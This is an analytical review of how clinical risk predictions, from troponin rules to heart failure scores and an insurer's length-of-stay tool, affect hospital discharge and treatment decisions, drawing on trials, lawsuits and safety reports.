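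The score estimated each patient's risk of dying within 7 and 30 days. ReachMD reports that doctors were advised to discharge patients early, within three days, if their risk was low over both periods, with follow-up care at the rapid clinic. High-risk patients were to stay in hospital. Doctors used their own judgement for patients in between, according to Latifi, a Johns Hopkins hospitalist who summarised the trial for The Hospitalist. The trial excluded nursing home residents and anyone who couldn't attend the clinic, so its results don't apply to many of the frailest patients.

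Within 30 days, 12.1% of patients in the new phase died or were admitted to hospital for a cardiovascular cause, compared with 14.5% under usual care. The adjusted hazard ratio was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.78 to 0.99), a 12% lower rate of such events. Within 20 months, the figures were 54.4% and 56.2%, with a hazard ratio of 0.95 (0.92 to 0.99). The 20-month figures are less certain because half of the patients in the new phase had less than five months of follow-up. Lee and colleagues also found fewer than six deaths or hospital admissions between discharge and the first clinic visit among low- and intermediate-risk patients.

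In COACH, the visible change in discharge decisions was that more high-risk patients stayed in hospital. According to Latifi's summary, early discharge of high-risk patients fell from 27% to 19%, while low-risk patients went home early about as often as before. (The wording is ambiguous and could also mean that high-risk patients made up 27% and then 19% of all early discharges. On either reading, doctors sent fewer high-risk patients home early.) The trial therefore gives little support to the claim that low scores freed beds by letting more patients go home safely.

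Those extra admissions probably do not fully explain the benefit. If a third of all patients were high-risk, an eight-point fall in their early discharges would mean that about 2.7 in every 100 patients stayed who would previously have gone home. The hazard ratio implies roughly 1.7 fewer deaths or hospital admissions per 100 patients, so staying would have had to prevent one of these outcomes in nearly two-thirds of the extra patients admitted. That seems too many, even for very ill people. The clinic probably contributed, because it offered quick care to patients who would have gone home anyway. However, the confidence interval extends almost to no effect, so the benefit may be small enough for the extra admissions alone to explain.

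The COACH trial can't separate the effect of the score from that of the clinic, because each hospital introduced them together. Pharmacy Times (2023) reports that the investigators acknowledged this limitation. A hospital that adopted the score without the clinic would be using an approach that COACH did not test.

### A blood test with a fixed rule

The largest gain in discharges comes from a much simpler prediction, based on the troponin test for heart muscle damage. A very low troponin level in someone with chest pain makes a heart attack unlikely. *High-Sensitivity Cardiac Troponin on Presentation to Rule Out Myocardial Infarction* (Anand, Lee and colleagues, 2021) reports on HiSTORIC, a stepped-wedge trial in which seven Scottish hospitals introduced a rule for what to do next based on the test result. The trial followed 31,492 patients whose first troponin result was within the normal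 range.

Under the old rule, doctors ruled out a heart attack if the level was normal at least six hours after the symptoms began. Patients who arrived earlier waited for another test, 6 to 12 hours after onset. The new rule had two parts:

- If the level was below 5 nanograms per litre on arrival, doctors ruled out a heart attack immediately, unless the symptoms had begun less than two hours before. In that case they repeated the test three hours after arrival.
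- If the level was 5 or above but still normal, they repeated the test after three hours and ruled out a heart attack if it had changed by less than 3 nanograms and remained normal.

In earlier work, the team had set the limit at 5 because it was the highest level at which more than 99.5% of patients would go 30 days without a heart attack or cardiac death. Accepting a 0.5% risk treats the harm of one failed discharge as equal to the benefit of 199 safe ones. NYU's 10% limit implied a ratio of nine. The Scottish rule was much stricter, though the comparison isn't entirely fair because most of NYU's adverse events were less serious than a heart attack.

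After the change, the average time from arrival to leaving hospital fell from 10.1 to 6.8 hours. The share of patients who went straight home from the emergency department rose from 50% to 71%. Staff had formal training and a web app to help them, and in 69% of cases they followed all three parts of the pathway that the researchers checked.

The trial failed to show that the new rule was as safe as the old one. Within 30 days of arrival, 0.4% of patients under the old rule and 0.3% under the new one had a heart attack or died of a cardiac cause after discharge. But the planned analysis, which adjusted for the season and for changes over time, estimated higher odds of these events under the new rule (odds ratio 1.97, 95% confidence interval 0.95 to 4.08). The researchers had decided in advance to accept at most five extra events per 1,000 patients, and the analysis could not rule out seven.

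A second planned analysis compared the same calendar months before and after the change and found about half as many events under the new rule (odds ratio 0.48, 0.29 to 0.80). It did not adjust for changes over time, so any general improvement in patients' health or care would make the rule look better. The later patients may have been somewhat healthier, as 21% had a history of ischaemic heart disease, compared with 26% of the earlier group. The 30-day data include only 113 events, too few to show which analysis is more accurate. The one-year result is more reassuring, because it includes 703 events and the adjusted odds ratio was 1.02 (0.74 to 1.40).

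*Safety of Using Risk Stratification Along With High-Sensitivity Cardiac Troponin* (2025) returned to the same patients and divided them by their first result:

| | Below 5, old rule | Below 5, new rule | 5 or above, old rule | 5 or above, new rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average time in hospital | 6.9 hours | 4.7 hours | 15.8 hours | 11.0 hours |
| Went home from the emergency department | 62% | 83% | 36% | 55% |
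| Of those, heart attack or cardiac death within a year | 0.6% | 0.3% | 3.4% | 2.4% |

In both groups, patients who went home did better under the new rule than under the old one. They should have done worse if the new rule had led doctors to discharge people who needed to stay. Of every 1,000 people who came to the emergency department, about 200 more went straight home under the new rule, but the number who went straight home and then had a heart attack or cardiac death within a year was about 7.4, compared with 7.6 under the old rule. The later patients' better heart health may account for some of this, but the difference between earlier and later patients would have to be large to hide serious harm.

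Many chest pain patients are in hospital mainly to find out whether they are having a heart attack, so a reliable negative result removes the main reason to stay. A COVID-19 patient with a green score, however, might still need oxygen, treatment for another disease or a place in a nursing home. The Scottish rule also specified what doctors should do and when, while NYU's doctors had to look for the colour and decide for themselves how to act on it.

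Trials of similar rules have had mostly consistent results. ReachMD reports that in LEGEND, at four Australian emergency departments, patients with a troponin level of 2 or less spent 3.6 fewer hours in hospital under a pathway that also involved them in the decision. Events within 30 days did not differ. RAPID-TnT, one of two other trials that Anand and colleagues describe, compared one-hour with three-hour testing in 3,378 patients. One-hour testing raised discharges from 32% to 45%. The rate of deaths and heart attacks within 30 days stayed within the trial's safety margin, but some secondary safety events were more common in the one-hour group.

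The exception is LoDED, a trial in 632 patients, in which a single-test rule did not increase the share who left within four hours. The trial enrolled only people with a normal ECG, and Anand and colleagues suspect that doctors already considered a heart attack unlikely enough in these patients to send them home without the rule.

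## How predictions lead to patients being sent home too early

A discharge is premature if a longer stay would have prevented more harm than it caused. None of the major discharge trials has shown that clinicians harmed patients by sending them home early because of a prediction. In the NYU trial, the score had no effect on when patients left, and in COACH, doctors sent fewer high-risk patients home early. The RAPID-TnT troponin trial found more deaths and heart attacks at one year in one large subgroup, but early discharge is unlikely to be the cause.

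Incident reports add little evidence so far. Rebecca Jones, whose agency collects safety reports from Pennsylvania's hospitals, said in the Betsy Lehman Center's *Rebecca Jones on recent trends in patient safety data* that few of them involved AI, and that those more often described AI as helping. Her agency, the Patient Safety Authority (2025), warns that AI-related events may go unreported because nobody may notice until much later that a clinician followed a wrong recommendation. Harm from early discharge could easily be missed in this way, since a patient who gets worse at home may go to a different hospital. 24x7's *AI in Diagnosis, Rural Care Gaps, Preventable Diseases* reports that ECRI, a patient-safety organisation, ranked AI in diagnosis as its top concern for 2026, but the ranking doesn't measure how many patients were injured.

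The concern therefore rests on several ways a prediction could lead to a bad discharge, and the evidence for them varies a great deal.

### Risk under treatment mistaken for risk at home

In the mid-1990s, a large American project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that those at high risk could be admitted and the others treated as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the most accurate models were neural networks, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical formula. Another method, which produced rules that people could read, revealed a problem. One of its rules was that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying than other pneumonia patients.

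In the data, pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than other pneumonia patients. They usually went straight to intensive care, and Caruana and colleagues attribute their lower death rate to that treatment. The model had correctly learned the risk for patients who receive intensive care, but the researchers wanted to use its predictions to decide who should receive it.

Invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose a department sends home any patient with a predicted risk of death below 5%.

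| Invented example | Die with hospital care | Would die at home | Deaths prevented by hospital care, per 100 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia with asthma | 3% | 12% | 9 |
| Pneumonia without asthma | 6% | 7% | 1 |

The model learns the risks in the first column. It gives patients with asthma a 3% risk, so the department sends them home, and 12 in every 100 die instead of the three who would have died if they had all stayed. The department keeps the other patients, which saves one in every 100. It has therefore sent home the group that would benefit most from staying. In the formula for the discharge threshold, p for a patient with asthma is 9%, because staying would lower the risk of death from 12% to 3%.

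Testing the model on more past patients wouldn't reveal the problem. About 3% of those with asthma would have died, as predicted, so the model would look well calibrated.

The project's researchers chose logistic regression over the neural networks for use on patients. They could have corrected the networks' asthma problem, but they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. The logistic regression model had learned the same asthma pattern, but the researchers could see the weight it gave to asthma and change it.

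Later work suggests their caution was justified. Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients, and fitted a model that shows each factor's effect on a separate graph. It again predicted lower risk for patients with asthma. It did the same for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, perhaps because they too receive earlier and more aggressive care. A later talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds heart disease. The speaker believed that the 1990s networks had also learned the patterns for chest pain and heart disease, although the readable rules had not included them.

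Repairing such a model is harder than finding the fault. An analyst can set the effect of asthma to zero or redraw the graph so that asthma raises the risk. But the analyst can't estimate the 12% in the example from the data, because few patients with asthma went without hospital care. Setting the effect to zero treats patients with asthma as having average risk, which may still be too low. Related items such as wheezing also stay in the model and may partly reproduce the same pattern.

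The size of the danger is also uncertain. Caruana and colleagues state that people with asthma have a much higher risk if they are not in hospital, but they report no outcomes for such patients. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, adds that people with asthma tend to seek care sooner, which also helps explain their low death rate. If they arrive with milder pneumonia, some of their lower risk would remain even if they were sent home. Nobody used the neural networks' predictions to send a patient home, so the harm in this case is inferred.

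Staff can suspect this error when a condition they consider dangerous lowers a patient's risk score. They should then ask what treatment the low-risk patients in the training data received. If most of them were treated intensively, the score is a poor guide to how a similar patient would do without that treatment. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, nevertheless considers the unrepaired model a good one for health insurers, who presumably want to know what happens under usual care.

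### An estimate that becomes a target

The best-known dispute about early discharge involves an insurer rather than a treating doctor. Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that provide the benefits of Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people. After a hospital stay, many members need post-acute care, such as rehabilitation in a nursing facility. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth built a tool called nH Predict, which estimates how many days of care a patient will need by comparing them with a database of about six million other patients.

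A predicted length of stay can help a family plan for the return home, but it becomes dangerous when someone treats it as an end date. Suppose similar patients need between 10 and 30 days, and half of them need more than 17. If the insurer stops paying on day 17, half of the patients lose cover before they are ready to leave, and many will leave anyway because they can't afford to stay. The recorded stays will also move closer to 17 days, so the tool will seem more accurate the next time someone checks it.

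The plaintiffs in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group* allege that UnitedHealth used the tool in roughly this way. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) summarises their claim as being that UnitedHealth used nH Predict to deny care in violation of members' insurance agreements. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, reports in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* that UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation. His family disagreed with the decision to stop and paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

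The newsletter also describes internal documents that set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the projected days. Employees who missed it risked discipline. For a 17-day stay, 1% is about four hours, and no forecast of an individual's recovery is that precise. If the target applied to the average over many patients, staff would have had more room to make exceptions, though they would have had to offset stays that were longer than projected with shorter ones.

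The company denies that the tool decides coverage. In Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, a spokesperson for Optum, the UnitedHealth division that includes naviHealth, said the tool is a guide for informing providers and families about the help a patient may need, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. Even if that is formally true, the prediction could still have a large influence, for example if it determined when staff reviewed a case and which result their managers hoped for. Only evidence about individual decisions can show how much influence it had.

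The claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate also comes from the suit. The figure is the share of challenged denials that were reversed, and according to the complaint only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Of 100,000 denials, that would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals. The appeals don't show how many of the other 99,800 denials were wrong, because patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. A reversal also overturns the insurer's decision, which may differ from the tool's estimate.

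Medicare Advantage plans denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023, according to federal figures reported by HEALTH CARE un-covered. Members appealed about 12% of these denials and won more than 80% of the appeals, which overturned roughly a tenth of all denials. For stays in skilled nursing facilities, plans reversed about 95% of appealed denials, and 97% where naviHealth had processed the request. These high reversal rates suggest that many patients who never appealed would also have won. The figures don't show how many of those patients went home and got worse.

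The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations examined the same insurers in an October 2024 staff report, *Refusal of Recovery*. It found that UnitedHealthcare denied 10.9% of requests for post-acute care in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022, while it was automating parts of its reviews. The timing suggests automation may have contributed to the increase, but the figures don't isolate the effect of nH Predict. They also cover requests to start care, whereas Lokken's family objected to the end of care already under way.

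Under Medicare's current rule, which applies to coverage from January 2024, plans must base decisions about medical necessity on the individual patient, including the medical history, the physician's recommendations and the clinical notes. The denials that led to the suit happened before that date. In February 2024, the agency that runs Medicare issued guidance saying that a plan may use an algorithm to predict the length of a stay but may not end post-acute care based on the prediction alone. The plan must first reassess the patient and find that they no longer need that level of care.

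The lawsuit is still far from a verdict. In February 2025, the judge allowed part of it to proceed (Law360, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group*). In March 2026, a magistrate judge granted all or part of the plaintiffs' document requests in six of seven categories (Becker's, *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*). The court then gave the plaintiffs until 14 September to submit expert evidence for class certification, the step at which it decides whether they can sue on behalf of all affected members (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026).

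On 10 August, UnitedHealth asked to add a new defence, the filed-rate doctrine, under which courts generally don't question prices filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs opposed this a week later, arguing in their *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that UnitedHealth had known since 2023 about their claim that members had overpaid for their insurance. At that point the parties had not argued class certification, and no court had decided whether nH Predict caused wrongful denials.

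The plaintiffs allege that nH Predict caused medical harm, but a judgment in their favor might not establish it. They argue that members overpaid because they paid for a proper review of their claims and received something worth less. They could win on that basis without proving that anyone deteriorated after leaving a facility too soon. The memorandum mentions compensation for broken contract terms as an alternative, but that also concerns what the insurer owed.

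Staff at a nursing facility can look for two signs that an insurer is relying on predictions to decide when coverage ends. Notices ending coverage may arrive on or near the predicted day without mentioning how the patient is doing, and the lengths of stay for that insurer's members may cluster around the predictions more tightly than those of other patients with similar injuries.

### A reassuring result that ends the search

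A doctor who orders a test for one disease may treat a negative result as proof that nothing serious is wrong, even though the test may have missed the disease or the patient may have another one. This happens even without AI. In CRICO's *Misinterpretation of CT Scan Delays Stroke Diagnosis*, an emergency clinician suspected a stroke, but a radiologist misread the scan as negative. The clinician stopped looking for a cause, although the physical signs didn't fit the result. The family sued, and the case settled for more than $500,000.

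Chest X-rays create the same risk. They miss about 20% of lung cancers, according to *Missed detection of lung cancer on chest X-rays*, an investigation by HSIB, England's national safety body. Its successor, HSSIB, warns that a clear report can falsely reassure general practitioners. If 50 patients with a persistent cough had lung cancer, about 10 would get a clear report at that rate. A computer reader with the same sensitivity would miss as many, and if its output looked more authoritative than a radiologist's report, doctors might be less willing to investigate further.

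In the best-documented deaths involving computer readings, the software reported a problem and the ambulance crew did not act on it. HSSIB's *12-lead electrocardiograms (ECGs) in ambulance services* describes a 29-year-old woman with chest and arm pain whose ECG software reported a probable heart attack. The two crew members, who each had more than eight years' experience, read the tracing as normal and told her so. She decided not to go to hospital and died later that day. In another case, the software detected an abnormality in an 85-year-old woman with nausea and vomiting. The crew discounted it because they had seen movement and interference produce false readings before. They left her at home with advice to call again if she got worse, and she died of a heart attack that afternoon.

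A coroner's report, Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Thomas Gibson*, describes a similar sequence in a hospital. The machine labelled a repeat ECG abnormal, but a junior doctor considered it normal. A more senior doctor recognised the abnormality but saw no need for immediate action, and Gibson went home and later died. In all three cases, clinicians overruled a correct warning from the software and the patient stayed at home. Sometimes they did so because earlier false alarms had led them to discount its warnings.

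ECG software could plausibly give false reassurance, but the cases are less clear. HSSIB found that the software's accuracy in detecting a major type of heart attack dropped significantly in borderline cases, where crews most need help. In a hospital study discussed on Dr. Smith's ECG Blog, the computer called 222 of 855 tracings normal. A cardiologist disagreed with 13 of the 222, and one of two emergency physicians thought that one of those 13 should have changed the patient's priority. With one possible mistake in 222, the confidence interval allowed for an error rate of up to 3%. The blog calls that rate too high for a possible emergency and describes a woman who survived after her heart stopped because of a completely blocked artery.

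British ambulance guidance quoted by HSSIB forbids crews from ruling out a heart attack on a normal ECG alone. Patients have died after clinicians wrongly judged an ECG harmless, though none of these cases shows a death after an AI tool wrongly cleared a patient for discharge. Before discharging a patient after a negative result, a clinician can ask what caused the symptom. If the only answer is that one disease is unlikely, the work-up is incomplete.

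### Patients between low and high risk

RAPID-TnT compared one-hour with standard three-hour troponin testing in four Australian emergency departments. It followed patients for a year, which makes it useful for checking whether the faster protocol sent people home too early. The one-hour protocol recommended discharge for patients whose troponin level was very low or was low and stable, admission for those whose level was high or changing quickly, and further observation for the rest.

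In the trial, doctors using the one-hour protocol also saw each patient's exact level. Hospitals in South Australia otherwise reported every level up to 29 nanograms per litre as "29 or less", because they feared that reporting smaller numbers would lead to unnecessary invasive tests. A level of 20 therefore looked slightly abnormal under the new protocol but unremarkable under the standard one.

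Lambrakis, Papendick and colleagues (2021), in *Late Outcomes of the RAPID-TnT Randomized Controlled Trial*, followed 3,270 patients for 12 months and counted deaths and heart attacks:

| First troponin level | One-hour protocol | Standard protocol | Hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 5.0% (82 of 1,638) | 3.8% (62 of 1,632) | 1.32 (0.95 to 1.83) |
| 29 or less | 3.6% (55 of 1,507) | 2.3% (34 of 1,486) | 1.60 (1.05 to 2.46) |
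| Above 29 | 20.6% (27 of 131) | 19.2% (28 of 146) | 1.05 (0.62 to 1.78) |

The overall difference could easily be due to chance. Among patients with a first level of 29 or less, the one-hour protocol was associated with about 14 more deaths or heart attacks per 1,000 patients. This was the group in which doctors using the two protocols saw different information, and the researchers had planned from the start to examine it.

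Early discharge doesn't explain the result well. The extra events were concentrated among patients whom the protocol had marked for observation or admission, and nobody whose highest level was below 5 died during the year. The difference also appeared after the first 30 days, whereas a heart attack missed in the emergency department would usually cause problems sooner.

Differences in later testing may explain some of the excess. Among patients with troponin levels of 29 or less, 7.0% of those under the one-hour protocol had a stress test or similar examination within 30 days, compared with 10.1% under the standard one. More of the one-hour group had a coronary angiogram, an invasive X-ray of the heart's arteries. Lambrakis and colleagues suggest that replacing stress tests in higher-risk patients may have contributed to the excess. If so, seeing the exact troponin result led doctors to look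 for heart disease in a different way or, where they dropped the stress test without a substitute, to stop looking.

There is a serious possibility that the late increase was due to chance. Lambrakis and colleagues call the subgroup analysis exploratory and did not adjust it for the number of comparisons. Another analysis of patients whose highest level was between 5 and 51 found no significant difference in events. The one-hour group had 25 deaths and the standard group had 12, but only five of the 13 additional deaths were cardiovascular, and undiagnosed heart disease doesn't easily explain the other eight. The American College of Cardiology's *Rapid Assessment of Possible ACS in the Emergency Department* (2019) concludes that the protocol appears safe for discharging low-risk patients early and that the late increase deserves further study.

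Staff should watch for patients who leave with a slightly raised troponin level, no diagnosis and no further test booked. A protocol that clearly labels only the lowest-risk and highest-risk patients can leave nobody responsible for those in between.

### Full wards and thin records

In a 2012 study of a cardiac intensive care unit, Kc and Terwiesch found that patients were more likely to leave the unit early when it was nearly full, and that those who left early were more likely to return to intensive care. The study involved no prediction software, so it shows the effect of demand for beds but not any contribution from AI.

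Predictions could worsen the effect of bed pressure on discharge decisions. A list of patients sorted from lowest to highest risk always has someone at the top, even on a day when nobody is fit to leave. A manager who has already decided to free three beds may simply take the first three names. A discharge forecast trained on data from a period when the hospital was full can also present the dates patients left under pressure as normal. Both effects are inferred, but a department can look for them by comparing the predicted risk of discharged patients, and the share who return, on full and quiet days.

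Missing information can also lower a patient's risk score. In Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia data, a missing blood urea nitrogen test was recorded as zero, and the model gave these patients a lower risk, probably because doctors don't order the test for patients who look healthy. Heart rate was recorded as zero for 91% of patients, because staff either hadn't measured it or had assumed it was normal.

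These gaps are informative only while the reason for them stays the same. On a crowded night, a patient may have no blood test because nobody had time to take one, but the model will still treat the gap as a sign of good health. Someone who rarely sees a doctor may have no recorded heart failure because nobody has looked for it. A patient can therefore receive a low risk score because their record is short, even though a short record should make a doctor cautious.

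Stronger evidence comes from a 2019 study by Obermeyer, Mullainathan and two colleagues of a commercial algorithm that chose patients for extra care. The algorithm used past health spending as a measure of illness. Less had been spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. The algorithm therefore understated the needs of people who had received less care. The study did not examine discharge, so it is an inference that the same fault sends patients home too early.

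A low risk score based on poor data is comparatively easy to spot, because a clinician can check how many of the model's inputs are missing, old or assumed to be normal before relying on the score. A score based on today's blood tests and vital signs is more trustworthy than the same score based on missing values.

### The harm of staying in hospital

Keeping patients in hospital whenever their risk is uncertain would not be safe either. Caruana and colleagues note that hospitals are dangerous, particularly for people with weak immune systems, and that outpatient treatment is safer and cheaper for low-risk patients. A patient who stays an extra night may catch an infection or lose strength from lying in bed.

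Confusing risk under treatment with risk at home can therefore lead clinicians to keep patients who would be safer at home, as well as to discharge patients who would be safer in hospital. In another invented example, 2% of a group of frail patients would die at home and 3% would die in hospital, because of infections they catch there. A model trained on hospital patients predicts 3%. A department with a threshold of 2.5% would keep them all, and ten more in every 1,000 would die than if they had gone home. For the patients with asthma in the earlier example, the mistake caused 90 extra deaths in every 1,000. In both cases the model's prediction is accurate for hospital care, but clinicians can't tell from it whether the patients would be safer in hospital or at home.

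The risks of a hospital stay, such as infection, are a good reason to send home patients whose own risk really is low, but they don't justify discharging patients a model has wrongly labelled low-risk. A department that has already counted avoided infections as a benefit of discharge shouldn't count them again when a case is doubtful.

The case for sending some patients with chest pain home is strong. *Clinical Outcomes, Healthcare Utilization, and Cost* compared the periods before and after a hospital system introduced a more sensitive troponin test. It covered 8,045 patients who had neither a heart attack nor a raised troponin level and went straight home from the emergency department. Within 30 days, five had a heart attack, four in the period before the new test and one in the period after, and two died. Even if another night in hospital had prevented all seven events, more than 1,100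 patients would have had to stay for each event prevented.

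## Using predictions to start, change or withhold treatment

A risk score estimates how likely a patient is to have an event, but to decide on a treatment, a doctor needs to know how much it would lower that patient's risk. A patient can be at very high risk because of something that no available treatment will change.

Suppose a hospital phones patients every week after they go home, and has room in the programme for 100 people:

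| Invented patient | Readmitted without the calls | Readmitted with the calls | Readmissions prevented per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: advanced cancer, often in hospital | 40% | 39% | 1 |
| B: new heart failure, confused by five new drugs | 15% | 10% | 5 |

A hospital that gives the places to the patients with the highest predicted risk will choose patients like A and prevent one readmission. Phoning patients like B, whose predicted risk is lower, would prevent five.

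Choosing by risk works well if the treatment removes the same fraction of everybody's risk. Let r be the risk without treatment, k the fraction of it that the treatment removes, H the harm of the event and C the harm and burden of the treatment itself. Treating is worthwhile when r × k × H is greater than C, or

r > C / (k × H)

If the event is 100 times as bad as the treatment and the treatment removes 20% of the risk, treatment is worthwhile when the patient's risk is above 5%. If the treatment removes only 2% of the risk, that threshold rises to 50%. In the example, k is 2.5% for patient A and 33% for patient B. Doctors using a tool that displays r still have to estimate k themselves.

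### Choosing patients by predicted benefit

Kaiser Permanente, which runs hospitals in northern California and insures their patients, has used risk predictions to choose which patients get support after discharge. In its Transitions Program, a case manager checks a patient's medicines, coordinates their care and phones them weekly for 30 days. The programme originally took patients whose predicted risk of death or unplanned readmission within 30 days was above 25%. According to Kaiser Permanente Division of Research's *Kaiser Permanente Transitions program shows encouraging results*, the programme reduced these patients' risk of readmission by 10% between 2010 and 2018, though that analysis was observational.

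Marafino, Schuler and colleagues (2020) argued that the patients at highest risk may gain less from such a programme than patients at lower risk. One estimate from around the same time was that the programme prevented about 1,250 readmissions a year, one for every 33 patients enrolled. Choosing patients by predicted benefit could raise this to as many as 4,458, one for every 23. Most of that increase would come from enrolling more patients, about 103,000 a year (4,458 × 23) instead of about 41,000 (1,250 × 33). If enrolment stayed at 41,000, preventing one readmission for every 23 patients would prevent about 1,800 a year.

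To predict benefit, Kaiser's researchers trained two models of readmission risk on the same kinds of patient data. They trained one on patients discharged in the roughly 300 days before each hospital joined the programme, and the other on patients discharged in the 300 days after. A new patient's predicted benefit is the first model's risk minus the second's. That difference also includes the effects of anything else that changed at the hospital during those 600 days, and small errors in either model can be large compared with it.

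The researchers then ran a randomised test in 19 hospitals from May to December 2022. They assigned 4,902 patients to the programme and 5,057 to usual care, all with a predicted risk below 25% but a high predicted benefit. The median predicted risk was about 13%. Within 30 days, 7.7% of the programme group had an unplanned readmission, compared with 8.2% of the usual care group. The adjusted risk ratio was 0.94 (95% confidence interval 0.81 to 1.06), so the programme may have prevented up to a fifth of readmissions or none. If the difference is real, staff would have to refer about 200 patients to prevent one readmission.

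Case managers cancelled some referrals, such as those for patients who already had home nursing, and could enrol patients from the usual care group. This probably diluted the measured effect somewhat, but an analysis intended to correct for it produced almost the same ratio, 0.95.

The trial tested the programme only on patients with a high predicted benefit, so even a clearly positive result would not have shown that choosing patients by predicted benefit is better than choosing them by risk. A direct test would randomise hospitals to fill the same number of places by either predicted benefit or risk.

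Kaiser's researchers rely partly on a comparison over time. Before the trial, there were 0.97 readmissions for every one that the risk score predicted. The ratio fell to 0.79 during the trial and was 0.81 afterwards, when all eligible patients entered the programme. The programme can explain little of this fall. Only about half of the patients were assigned to it during the trial, and their readmission rate was about 6% lower than the others', which would reduce the overall ratio by about 3%, from 0.97 to 0.94. The ratio also didn't fall again when the other half entered the programme.

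Data from before the trial also show how observational comparisons can mislead. Staff had referred 4,113 similar low-risk patients to the programme, and 12.5% of them died or returned within 30 days, compared with 9.9% of those not referred. After adjustment for recorded differences, the risk was still 15% higher among referred patients. Staff had probably picked patients who worried them for reasons the record didn't include, since the calls are unlikely to have made anyone sicker.

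### A one-year risk of death for patients with heart failure

REVEAL-HF tested whether doctors treat patients differently when they know the prognosis. Ahmad, Desai and colleagues randomised 3,124 patients in the Yale New Haven hospitals between November 2019 and March 2021 (*Alerting Clinicians to 1-Year Mortality Risk in Patients Hospitalized With Heart Failure*, 2022). For half the patients, the health record calculated the probability of death within a year and displayed it to the clinician. *The Hospitalist* reports that the alert appeared as the clinician entered orders and showed a coloured bar running from very low to very high risk.

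The primary outcome, readmission within 30 days or death within a year, occurred in 38.9% of patients in the alert group and 39.3% in the usual care group (p = 0.89). Given the uncertainty in this result, the alert could have prevented about four of these outcomes per 100 patients or caused about three. Clinicians prescribed the same heart failure drugs at discharge in both groups, and they implanted defibrillators and referred patients to palliative care equally often. In the two highest risk categories, a smaller share of patients were referred to palliative care with the alert than without it (15.6% against 23.4% for high risk and 40% against 50% for very high risk), but neither difference was significant.

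In Healio's *REVEAL-HF* (2022), Tariq Ahmad, who led the trial, said that clinicians did not know what to do with the information and that risk scores need to come with recommendations. Only 23% of the patients had a left ventricular ejection fraction (the share of blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat) of 40% or less. At the time, most of the drugs and devices known to prolong life in heart failure had been shown to do so only in patients with a low ejection fraction. For most of the others, doctors had little they could start or increase in response to a high risk of death.

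Ahmad and colleagues also found that patients at higher predicted risk tended to receive the standard drugs less often, in both groups. Some of this may be undertreatment, which an alert should reduce. But heart failure drugs lower blood pressure and can strain the kidneys, so the patients most likely to die are often those who tolerate them worst. The score did not distinguish frail patients who couldn't take a drug from patients whose doctors had forgotten to prescribe it.

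The numbers on the screen may also have been too low. Kim (2022), in *Provision of 1-year mortality data for patients hospitalized with heart failure*, reports that 25.1% of patients had a predicted risk below 5%, 48.7% between 5% and 15%, and 20.0% between 15% and 30%. That leaves about 6% at high or very high risk. If every patient had been at the top of their category, and everyone in the two highest categories had died, the death rate would have been

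0.251 × 5% + 0.487 × 15% + 0.200 × 30% + 0.062 × 100% ≈ 21%

In fact, 26% to 27% died within a year. Kim's summary gets some other details of the trial wrong, so the categories may be wrong too. If they are right, the alert labelled nearly three-quarters of patients low or very low risk, even though more than a quarter of all patients died. The model's AUROC of 0.74 does not show this.

Clinicians could record whether they agreed with the estimate. According to Kim, they answered "not sure" in 63.6% of responses and called the estimate appropriate in 29.3%, too low in 5.3% and too high in 1.7%. The typical clinician saw only five alerts during the trial, so they had little practice in using an unfamiliar number. Clinicians also treated patients from both groups, but with so few alerts they can't have carried much over from one group to the other.

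### A score shown after the doctor had made a plan

MARS-ED is a more extreme example of an accurate score that changed nothing. The study tested RISKINDEX, a machine-learning score for the risk of death within 31 days, in the emergency department of Maastricht University Medical Center in the Netherlands. RISKINDEX uses only age, sex and at least four routine laboratory results from the first two hours (van Dam, van Doorn and colleagues, 2024, *Machine learning for risk stratification in the emergency department (MARS-ED) study protocol*).

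The doctors first assessed the patient fully. A researcher then asked how worried they were, how ill the patient seemed, and whether they would be surprised if the patient died within 31 days. If the patient was in the intervention group, the researcher also showed the doctors RISKINDEX and the average risk for someone of the same age and sex, then asked whether they wanted to change the treatment plan. The possible changes included more tests, admission or discharge, a call to intensive care, and new or lifted limits on treatment.

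ReachMD's *MARS-ED Trial* (2026) reports that 6.9% of 1,303 patients died within 31 days. RISKINDEX had an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.73 to 0.76 for the doctors' answers to the three questions and 0.65 to 0.75 for older scores such as the National Early Warning Score. But the doctors changed the plan for only one of the 644 patients whose score they saw. Admissions, length of stay and use of intensive care were similar whether or not doctors saw the score, and 45 patients died in each group.

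The result is precise enough to rule out a moderate effect on what doctors said they would do. The 95% confidence interval for one change in 644 patients extends to about 0.9%, below the 2% difference the researchers designed the trial to detect. The trial was too small to provide much evidence about deaths.

Agreement between doctors and the score can't fully explain why doctors so rarely acted on it. The score put the patient at higher risk than the doctor expected in 26.6% of cases, about 170 patients, and at lower risk in 24.6%. Doctors acted on at most one of these higher scores, even though the score was more accurate than they were.

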